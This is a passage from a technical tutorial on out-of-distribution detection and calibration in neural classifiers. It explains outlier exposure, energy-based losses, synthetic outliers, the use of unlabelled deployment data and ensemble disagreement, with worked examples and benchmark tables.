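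The gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. This is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ for "truck" and $0.011 - 0.1 = -0.089$ for each of the others. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so it lowers the "truck" logit and raises the other nine. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the gap between "truck" and the others would shrink from 4.39 to 3.51, and the probability of "truck" would fall from 90% to 79%. In practice the step changes the network's weights, which also determine its predictions for real trucks. The gradient for a labelled example has the same form, but $1/K$ is replaced by 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Outlier exposure is therefore ordinary training in which the outliers have a soft label of 10% for every class.

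With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, we can solve for the best prediction at each input separately. If $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the density of labelled examples and $q(x)$ the density of auxiliary outliers, the best prediction is a weighted average of the two targets:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,q(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,q(x)}$$

Confidence falls where training examples are rare relative to the auxiliary outliers. Liu and Ziebart's worst-case solution behaves similarly, with another distribution in place of the outliers. Where the densities of training examples and outliers are both zero, the formula gives 0/0, so the loss doesn't determine the prediction.

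The formula can also be used to calculate the effect of any remaining overlap. Suppose 10% of the labelled photographs are dogs, λ is 0.5, and 1% of the outliers are dogs that look just like the labelled ones. The best prediction for a dog then assigns the correct label a probability of 96%. If 10% of the outliers are dogs, that probability falls to 70%. Deleting the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images leaves other photographs of dogs in the collection, but they are probably a small share of it.

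### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned eight classifiers and tested each on eight to ten sources of outliers not seen in training, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. The table gives the average AUROC for each classifier.

| Classifier's task | Outliers used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
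| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet, other classes | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet, other classes | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup topics | Wikipedia | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Question types | Wikipedia | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Wikipedia | 61.6% | 89.3% |

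Some of the learning clearly carried over to new kinds of outlier. The house-number classifier, whose training outliers were photographs of ordinary scenes and objects, became better at detecting emojis and photographed letters.

But the method's gains were much smaller than average in some near-OOD cases. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 64.7% to 95.7% on Gaussian noise but only from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The scene classifier's AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 scene categories missing from its training set. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved more, from 87.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-100 photographs.

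Outlier exposure also improved calibration when the test data included outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the networks on equal numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers, counting every answer to an outlier as wrong. For CIFAR-10, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.4% for a network with logits divided by a tuned constant, and 9.3% for one that also had outlier exposure. Because a ten-class softmax cannot report a confidence below 10%, they rescaled the confidence so that 10% became zero, which reduced the gap to 6.7%. The model's confidence on outliers became more appropriate, but its answers on familiar photographs were no more accurate after fine-tuning.

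They also applied the loss to language models, training them to give every possible next word equal probability on Wikipedia text. This training would make a model bad at generating encyclopedic text, but the experiment used the models only to detect outliers, by flagging text to which they gave low probability. For a word-level model of newspaper text, the average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%.

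### Thresholds on energy

Equal probabilities leave one property of the logits undetermined. Adding the same number to all ten logits changes no probability, so ten logits of 12 satisfy the outlier loss as well as ten logits of 0. Liu, Wang, Owens and Li (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a loss that also controls this overall level. It uses the *energy* of an input,

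$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Large logits give low energy. The loss has one threshold for labelled inputs, $m_{\text{in}}$, and a higher one for outliers, $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

Training adds λ times this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy. If the thresholds are −20 for labelled photographs and −5 for outliers, an outlier with ten logits of 12, and therefore an energy of −14.3, has a penalty of $9.3^2$, or about 86. Gradient descent lowers all ten logits together until they reach about 2.7, where the energy is −5 and the penalty disappears. A labelled photograph with an energy of −25 has no penalty, and one with an energy of −14 has a penalty of 36.

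One argument for this loss is that the level of the logits helps distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that familiar images tend to produce larger internal features than unfamiliar ones, and that scores sensitive to this size, including energy, were the most consistent across their tests. The penalty also stops once an outlier's energy reaches a threshold, whereas the uniform target penalises the model until its probabilities are exactly equal. The disadvantage is that the developer must also set two thresholds, and suitable values depend on the scale of the network's logits.

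Using energy as the score may help less once a network has trained on well-matched outliers. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 94.5% with energy and 93.4% with the maximum softmax probability. After outlier exposure with the uniform target, both scores gave 98.6%. These results compare scoring methods and don't test the energy loss.

### An extra class for everything else

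Another option is to add an eleventh output, "other", and train the model to give outliers that label. The school bus then has a correct label, so the model can give all ten known classes a probability near zero instead of spreading its probability across them.

The network learns the "other" class from examples, as it does any other class, so it won't necessarily assign "other" to an input unlike both the labelled photographs and the collected outliers. Hein and colleagues' result for ReLU networks applies here too. Far from the data, confidence in some class approaches 1, but that class need not be "other". Li and colleagues argue that adding such a class doesn't solve the underlying problem. The network still only has to learn the features that separate the known classes from the outliers it was shown, and the same is true with the uniform target.

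Experiments disagree about whether a reject class or the uniform target works better. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model with a reject class benefited from outlier exposure but still detected outliers less well than a ten-class model with the uniform target. In *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the reject class worked about as well as the uniform target or somewhat better, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the network with the reject class was 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

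### Softer labels for the outliers

Wan and colleagues object to treating all labels as equally wrong. A school bus resembles a truck much more than a cat, but the uniform target gives "truck" and "cat" 10% each. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), labels each outlier with the model's own prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1. Training adjusts $T$ along with the weights.

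In the earlier example, the "truck" logit exceeds the others by $\ln 81$. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ reduces the gap to $\ln 9$, so the new target is 50% for "truck" and 5.6% for each other label. The gradient on the "truck" logit is now $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, half its previous value. In the paper's experiments, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then drifted down towards the end of training.

For this prediction, halving λ would have the same effect as the softer label. The two differ for other predictions, because the softened target changes with the input. For any fixed $T$ above 1, the target is flatter than the prediction, so the pull stops only when all the probabilities are equal. The softer label mainly slows the approach to the same end point.

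Wan and colleagues compared the methods using the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, with a ResNet-18 throughout. The auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet classes that were neither known classes nor test outliers. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
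| No outliers | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| Uniform target | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.5 / 88.2 |
| Extra class | 94.8 / 96.7 | 88.9 / 83.7 | 84.2 / 89.8 |
| Softened labels | 95.6 / 97.0 | 88.3 / 86.0 | 85.6 / 89.2 |

The softened labels did at least as well as the uniform target in every column. The largest gain was on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, but it depended on the network. With a WideResNet, the AUROC rose only from 88.9% to 89.7%.

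It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the labels' information about what each outlier resembles. As a control, Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, which contain no such information. These labels raised the AUROC on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 84.1%, more than half of the full gain, although results varied considerably between runs. They didn't help with far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10.

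Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. They define separation as the model's average confidence on ordinary inputs minus its average confidence on outliers, and argue that pushing the model's predictions on outliers all the way to equal probabilities can reduce it. But for a given confidence on ordinary inputs, separation is largest when the model predicts equal probabilities on every outlier. The uniform target can therefore only do harm indirectly, by lowering the confidence on real trucks or by generalising badly to new outliers.

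On ImageNet-200, a network trained without outliers did better on far-OOD inputs than networks trained with any of the three methods. T2FNorm, a training method that also uses no outliers, reached 93.4%.

### Choosing the outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed that the choice of outliers matters. When they made outliers by adding noise to training photographs, the network learned to recognise the noise and detected other outliers no better than before. Real photographs worked, provided they were varied. They used classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a detection score that accounts for how rare outliers are. The score was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, after which more classes barely helped. The number of images mattered less, and using only 50,000 photographs from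 80 Million Tiny Images made a negligible difference.

Outliers can also be too easy to distinguish from the training data. In the text experiments, detection was much better when Hendrycks and colleagues first processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the classifier's own data. Otherwise, the network could reduce the loss by learning a superficial difference between the two datasets. When they gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest cases but became slightly worse on noise.

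Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared three sets of outliers for training CIFAR-100 classifiers: house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and generated images that look much like CIFAR-100 photographs but belong to none of its classes. Tiny ImageNet served only as a test set. The table shows a WideResNet's AUROC on each test set except the one whose outliers it trained on.

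| Outliers used in training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Generated near-OOD | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 80.5% | 62.7% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | – | 83.0% | 64.4% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | – | 64.5% | 83.0% |
| Generated near-OOD | 87.2% | 84.3% | – | 85.6% |

Training on the generated images improved detection most on every test set, and the ranking was the same with a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet. Training on near outliers also improved detection of more distant ones, but training on house numbers or CIFAR-10 hardly improved detection of the generated images, and the AUROC stayed below 65%. Each of the three sets reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

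The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because the three sets also differ in variety. The house-number images show only digits, CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the generator learned from photographs of a hundred classes. Mukhoti and colleagues also describe their work as preliminary.

These comparisons concern how outliers relate to the known classes. Wang and colleagues instead studied how training outliers relate to test outliers. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with 300,000 random photographs raised the average AUROC over six test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. They then tried the method on larger tasks, including classifying all 1,000 ImageNet classes and distinguishing bird species, car models or aircraft models. In these tasks, the test outliers were classes left out of training, divided into easy and hard by how closely they resembled the known ones. The training outliers came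 from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a large collection of photographs from the web. The table gives AUROC for easy and hard outliers, with the largest logit as the score.

| Outliers used in training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
| Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 |
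| YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 84.0 / 71.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

The scene photographs helped a little on ImageNet, but every other result became worse. For easy aircraft, training on web photographs from YFCC15M, a very large and general collection, lowered the AUROC by more than 16 points, so size and variety were evidently not enough. A network learns little from a street scene about how an unknown aircraft differs from a known one. It may even learn to treat anything with wings and a tail as familiar, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

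To check their explanation, Wang and colleagues used a network's internal features to measure the average distance from each test outlier to its nearest neighbours among the auxiliary outliers. Detection was worse when this distance was greater, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. A correlation across a handful of datasets could have other causes, such as the difficulty of the test sets. But when they kept the CIFAR-10 task and replaced the 300,000 random photographs with the much larger YFCC15M, the results did not improve. They conclude that the method's strong results on small benchmarks come largely from overlap between the training and test outliers.

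The same explanation fits an unusual result from Wan and colleagues. Far-OOD inputs are usually easier to detect, but after training with the uniform target, their CIFAR-100 network detected near-OOD inputs better (88.3%) than far-OOD ones (81.4%). The auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet, as did one of the two near-OOD test sets, while the far-OOD sets contained digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. A test input's resemblance to the auxiliary outliers may have mattered more than its distance from the known classes.

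For a developer, this means starting with the inputs that the system is likely to receive by mistake. A food classifier whose users sometimes upload selfies should train on selfies and other phone photos, and an aircraft classifier should train on aircraft types it isn't meant to recognise. To find out whether the training also works on other kinds of outliers, the developer needs test outliers from a source not used in training. Removing images that appear in both sets isn't enough, because the remaining images can still be very similar.

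## Training without collected outliers

Outliers for training should resemble the inputs that a system will receive by mistake, but often nobody has collected any. A hospital that trains a classifier on one eye disease may have no images of the others. The developer can then lower the model's confidence on the training data alone, generate artificial outliers, or use the unlabelled inputs that the system receives in use. In published tests, unlabelled inputs usually give the largest gains, because they include the outliers that the system actually encounters.

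### Lowering confidence on the training data

*Label smoothing* changes the targets by taking a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the correct label and spreading it evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others.

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) tested an *entropy penalty*, which keeps the original labels but subtracts $\beta$ times the prediction's entropy from the loss. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.3$, the loss on a labelled photograph is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of about 85%.

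A network that already classifies its training examples correctly can still reduce the cross-entropy by scaling up all its logits, which raises its confidence. *LogitNorm*, from *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), prevents this by dividing the logit vector by its length times a constant before computing the loss. The network can then reduce the loss only by changing the proportions between logits.

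None of these losses uses points outside the training data. Suppose a classifier with one input $x$ and one weight $w$ gives class A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The training examples are at $x = 1$ for class A and $x = -1$ for class B. Ordinary training keeps increasing $w$. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ stops it at $w = \ln 19$, or about 2.9, where the classifier is 95% confident on both examples. At $x = 3$, where there is no training data, it is over 99.9% confident. This is less confident than it would be without smoothing, but still more confident than on the training examples, so a detector that flags low confidence would rank the unfamiliar input as more familiar than the training examples.

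Deep networks don't always behave like this, but the gain in detection is unreliable. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on six sets of outliers and found an average AUROC of 92.1% with LogitNorm and 92.9% with ordinary cross-entropy.

These losses are better suited to covariate shift, where the aim is to keep confidence in line with accuracy. *MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) builds on the *focal loss*, which multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. This gives less weight to examples where $p$ is already high, which has an effect similar to an entropy penalty. MaxEnt adds constraints from the training labels. In its simplest version, the classes are numbered, and the constraints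 tie the average class number under the prediction both to the average over the training set (4.5 for ten equally common classes numbered from 0 to 9) and to the number of the correct class.

The table shows the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The first three datasets contain artificially corrupted photographs. The last three contain tissue slides, wildlife photographs and satellite images taken under new conditions.

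| Test set | Error, cross-entropy | Error, focal loss | Error, MaxEnt | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.5% | 9.3% | 8.7% | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10.2% | 8.8% | 6.3% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 15.7% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| Tissue slides | 15.5% | 12.4% | 12.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | 30.6% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
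| Satellite images | 39.8% | 33.1% | 5.6% | 64.9% | 65.6% |

Calibration improved on every dataset, and accuracy changed little except on Tiny ImageNet-C, where it fell by three points. It is less clear why the constraints help, since the loss depends on how the classes are numbered, and that numbering is arbitrary. Neo and colleagues assume that classes are about as common in use as in training, and expect the method to do poorly if their frequencies change a lot.

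### Generating outliers

Directly training a model to be less confident outside its training data requires points from outside that data. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a generator to produce these points. The generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real ones.

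The generator's loss has two parts. One falls when the discriminator mistakes the generated images for real ones, which draws them towards the training data. The other falls when the classifier gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, which moves the images away from regions where it is confident. Minimising both together should produce images at the edge of the data. The classifier trains on these images with the uniform target from outlier exposure, and the networks take turns updating.

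At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a CIFAR-10 classifier flagged 39.1% of scene photographs as unfamiliar with this training, up from 14.0% without it. For a house-number classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. The method relies on low confidence at the edge of the data carrying over to inputs farther out. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) showed in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that confidence can still become arbitrarily high far from the data.

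### Virtual outliers in feature space

Generating realistic photographs is expensive. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generated only *features*, the numbers that the network's last layer receives. The procedure is:

1. Store recent features for each class and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
2. Draw many random points from each Gaussian and keep the least likely ones as virtual outliers.
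3. Compute the energy of the real features and the virtual outliers, using the last layer's logits.
4. Pass each energy through a small learned function that outputs the probability that the input is familiar, and penalise wrong answers.
5. Add this penalty, times a weight, to the ordinary classification loss.

Suppose, in one dimension, that cats have features around 0 and dogs around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The logits are $5 - x$ for "cat" and $x - 5$ for "dog". If we draw 10,000 points from the cat distribution during training, the least likely one typically lies about 3.9 from the mean, in either direction.

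| Point | Feature | Probability of "cat" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | 0 | 99.995% | −5.0 |
| Virtual outlier on the dogs' side | 3.9 | 90% | −1.2 |
| Virtual outlier on the far side | −3.9 | over 99.999% | −8.9 |

Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input, but the outlier on the far side has lower energy than the average cat. Changing the weights of a linear last layer can't raise the energy of both outliers above that of the average cat, because with such a layer energy is a concave function of the features. The average energy of two points equally far on either side of the mean therefore can't exceed the energy at the mean. Here that average is −5.05. The learned function in step 4 avoids this problem by treating both unusually high and unusually low energies as unfamiliar, which a detector that uses the energy directly can't do.

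A one-dimensional example also makes the outliers look more extreme than they are. With 100 independent features, a typical cat lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in many directions add up. The most extreme of 10,000 draws lies only about 12.7 standard deviations away. This may explain why Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that VOS can place outliers inside clusters of real features.

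### Choosing where to put the virtual outliers

Newer methods choose more carefully where to place synthetic outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) places them in directions along which a class's features hardly vary. For each class, the method sets aside the main directions of variation, which together account for about 90% of the variance. It then moves from the class mean along one of the remaining directions, or their average, until the Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out familiar examples. The loss requires these points to have higher energy than real features by a margin.

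With 100 independent Gaussian features, those percentiles are 11.2 and 11.7 standard deviations from the mean. A real cat can be that far away by deviating a little in all 100 directions. The synthetic point is just as far away, but it deviates in only one direction, which is unusual for a real cat.

Karzanov and Detyniecki report the following AUROC figures, all using energy as the score.

| Outliers in the test | No added loss | VOS | Geometric method |
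|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped colours | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| New dog breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Defective industrial objects | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |

VOS made detection of defective objects much worse, so badly placed outliers can do more harm than having none. The eye disease result is the most relevant to a real clinic, and it is still far from reliable. The coloured digits are a poor test of semantic shift because a 7 is still a 7 in a different colour, so the test rewards a model for rejecting digits it was trained to recognise. In the dog results without the added loss, energy gave an AUROC of 88.4% but the largest logit reached only 58.4%. The two normally give similar results, so the baselines may not have been trained or tested in the same way.

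Li and Zhang looked for a wider range of outliers with HamOS, a method that starts midway between the features of two neighbouring classes and moves in several rounds towards points farther from both. It measures this distance using the $k$-th nearest training feature in each class. Each round uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that gives the point a random push and follows its motion for a few steps, like a ball on a landscape that is lower where the point is farther from both classes. HamOS rejects a new position if it is too similar to a known class. It keeps the position after every round, so the outliers range from mild to extreme.

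On CIFAR-10, HamOS reached an average AUROC of 97.1% over five test sets, compared with 91.4% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 83.6% and 81.4%. HamOS also uses a loss called CIDER, which pulls each class's features into a tight cluster, and it scores inputs by their distance to the training features. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a similar distance score reached 93.0%, and CIDER alone raised this to 95.8%, so the synthetic outliers added the last 1.3 points. Accuracy on familiar photographs was about half a point lower than without the extra training.

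Another method, *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), mixes the features of two classes. In classifiers that have trained for a long time, the class means tend to lie at equal distances from a common centre and from each other. With ten classes, the midpoint between two means is then only two-thirds as far from the centre as the means are. The method therefore trains mixed features to lie closer to the centre than real ones, using a small extra network that it discards after training.

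BootOOD reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 83.1% on CIFAR-100, but with a different scoring rule for each dataset. Scoring by the length of the feature vector worked best on CIFAR-10 but gave 43.1% on CIFAR-100, worse than chance. BootOOD beat outlier exposure in its own CIFAR-100 comparison, but Wan and colleagues' version of outlier exposure, which used outliers from ImageNet, reached 88.3% on the same benchmark.

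All these methods build outliers from features the network already computes. If the network computes the same features for dogs and cats, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a synthetic point placed away from the cats doesn't represent a dog.

### Worst-case noise and a guarantee

Noise can be generated in any amount, but a network easily learns to recognise it. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), the strongest version of Hein and colleagues' noise training, makes this harder by changing the pixels of each noise image, within a fixed limit, to search for the version that makes the network most confident. ACET assumes that low confidence around noise will carry over to other inputs, and it doesn't guarantee low confidence where the search misses a point with higher confidence.

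Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards Neural Networks that Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtained a guarantee by changing the output itself. They fit one density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to familiar inputs and another, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, to outliers. The classifier's prediction $p(y \mid x)$ then counts only in proportion to how familiar the input is:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x)\,p(y \mid x) + 1/K}{r(x) + 1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

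Here $\pi_{\text{in}}$ and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ are the assumed shares of familiar inputs and outliers. Since $p(y \mid x)$ is at most 1, the confidence is at most $(r + 1/K)/(r + 1)$, whatever the network's weights are.

Suppose there are ten classes, familiar inputs and outliers have equal shares, and both densities are one-dimensional Gaussians centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 for familiar inputs and 3 for outliers. The confidence can then be at most 40% at a distance of 2 from the centre, 15% at a distance of 3 and 10.2% at a distance of 4. It is also limited to 78% at the centre, where the model should be confident, although a smaller assumed share of outliers would raise that limit.

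The guarantee also covers whole neighbourhoods. One can calculate the highest possible value of $p_{\text{in}}$ and the lowest possible value of $p_{\text{out}}$ within a radius $R$ of $x$, and together they bound the confidence everywhere in that ball. If the Gaussians for outliers are wider than those for familiar inputs, the bound approaches $1/K$ as the distance from the data grows. The distance at which the model becomes uncertain depends on the fitted densities.

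Meinke and Hein tested the guarantee on balls around noise images. It kept the model's confidence barely above 10% throughout each ball, while other leading detectors failed when an attacker searched the same balls for high-confidence images. The guarantee is much weaker for photographs that resemble the training data in pixel space, because a photograph of an unknown class can have a high density under $p_{\text{in}}$, and the bound then allows high confidence. The method also still uses collected outliers. Meinke and Hein trained the classifier and the outlier density on 80 Million Tiny Images, although the guarantee far from the data doesn't depend on that choice.

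### Unlabelled inputs from the system's own use

A running system receives an unlabelled mix of familiar inputs and outliers. WOODS, from *Training OOD Detectors in Their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022), trains a detector to flag as many of these inputs as possible while flagging only a small share of the labelled training examples and keeping classification error low. Flagging familiar inputs would usually mean flagging similar labelled examples too, so the detector mostly has to flag real outliers.

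*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) removed the limits and applied the outlier exposure loss to the whole unlabelled set. This also penalises confidence on familiar inputs, but the labelled examples of the same classes push that confidence back up, while nothing does so for the unknown classes.

In the outlier exposure formula, suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and half the unlabelled inputs are familiar. The best prediction then assigns a probability of $(1 + 0.025)/1.25$, or 82%, to the correct label of a familiar input, and 10% to each class for an input that resembles none of the labelled examples. The model is underconfident on familiar inputs, but a threshold between 10% and 82% separates the two groups.

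Choi and colleagues draw two guidelines from their analysis:

- The unlabelled set should include unknown inputs similar to those that the model will meet in use.
- If it does, there is no need to remove the familiar ones.

The proof that a threshold can separate familiar from unknown inputs requires that the two groups don't overlap, that each input has only one correct label, and that training comes close to the lowest achievable loss. It covers inputs near those in the unlabelled set.

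The table gives their results with a WideResNet, averaged over four sets of outliers. The score is the maximum softmax probability, except for WOODS, which has its own detector.

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 94.7% | 70.3% | 73.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 94.7% | 81.1% | 75.7% |
| WOODS | 94.8% | 94.7% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
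| Confidence minimisation | 99.6% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 71.2% |

The comparison with outlier exposure mostly shows the value of having outliers similar to those in the test. The unlabelled and test images were different photographs from the same datasets, whereas outlier exposure used a general collection.

Even training on outliers from the same classes the model will face at test time may not help when those classes are similar to the known ones. Choi and colleagues trained a network on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 50 as outliers. The AUROC fell slightly, from 75.4% to 74.3%, and accuracy on the known classes fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. When they split CIFAR-10 into five known and five unknown classes, the AUROC rose from 75.7% to 81.2%, and accuracy fell by about one point.

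Peng and colleagues found that sorting the unlabelled data helps. Their unlabelled set, Tiny ImageNet, contained some images from the known classes, while most of the test outliers came from other datasets. Outlier exposure on the unsorted set gave an AUROC of 88.9% on CIFAR-10, below the 92.9% for ordinary training. Their method uses an energy score to estimate how familiar each unlabelled image looks to the model. Images that look more familiar than 90% of the labelled examples join the training set with a predicted label. Images that look less familiar than 70% of the labelled examples serve as outliers, and the method discards the rest. The AUROC rose to 97.5%. FPR95 was 13.1%, compared with 20.5% when the method used every image as either a training example or an outlier.

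The second guideline applies only if the first holds, so this result doesn't contradict it. The outliers in Tiny ImageNet resembled only some of the test outliers, so there was less benefit to offset the penalty on known classes. A developer who isn't sure that the unlabelled data match future inputs should therefore sort the data.

### Using the model's own mistakes

Choi and colleagues also adapted their method to inputs whose correct label is known. They trained a classifier and split a labelled validation set into the examples it classified correctly and those it misclassified. Then they fine-tuned it, adding the correctly classified examples to the training data and penalising confidence on the misclassified ones. This needs no outliers, but it assumes that mistakes on ordinary data resemble those the model will make after a shift.

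A fair comparison for the penalty is fine-tuning a network on all the validation examples with their correct labels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 56.4% with ordinary training, 57.6% with this fine-tuning and 59.4% with the penalty. On tissue slides from new hospitals, the figures were 63.1%, 72.8% and 78.7%, although results varied by several points between runs. The penalty therefore sometimes improved accuracy as well as the warning signal, but it did no better than fine-tuning on later satellite images. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 96.2% compared with 94.7% for the penalty.

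### Training classifiers to disagree

A single classifier may rely on a pattern that holds only in the training data. Suppose every waterbird in the training set appears on water and every land bird on land. A classifier that uses the background fits the data as well as one that uses the bird, and both could be confident about a waterbird in a forest.

Two methods train several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains them one after another. For two classes, if the first classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of $p_1$ and the second gives it $p_2$, the added loss is

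$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big].$$

If both classifiers give 90%, the loss is 1.71. If the second gives 10% instead, the loss falls to 0.20. The second classifier still has to label the training photographs correctly, so it can reduce the loss only by finding another pattern that fits them, such as the shape of the bird. Pagliardini and colleagues report that this improves both outlier detection and predictions under shift.

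*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several output layers on one shared network. Its loss penalises mutual information between the layers' predictions on unlabelled inputs, so that one layer's prediction reveals as little as possible about another's. DivDis then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose which output layer to keep.

Both methods assume that some of the unlabelled inputs break the misleading pattern. If every unlabelled waterbird is also on water, the classifiers have to disagree about photographs that the first one labels correctly, and the second may learn something useless.

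Disagreement between networks can also serve as an outlier score. Choi and colleagues compared their method, confidence minimisation, with ERD, which trains several networks to disagree on unlabelled data. On the standard tests, the two performed about equally well, with AUROCs above 99%, but ERD needed three times as much computation. With five known and five unknown CIFAR-10 classes, ERD reached 79.3%, slightly less than confidence minimisation.

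When two classifiers confidently disagree about the waterbird in the forest, averaging their predictions gives a probability near 50%. That is uncertain enough to justify sending the photograph to a person, but to label it correctly, someone still has to find out which classifier is right.

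## Training a model to report epistemic uncertainty

An average near 50% for the waterbird in the forest can come from two classifiers that predict opposite classes with high confidence or from two that each give a probability near 50%. Several methods train a model to report its epistemic uncertainty separately, so that these cases can be distinguished.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Suppose $M$ models, or members, give label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same input, and $H$ is the entropy. The uncertainty of their average splits into two parts:

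$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) \;+\; I(y; m)$$

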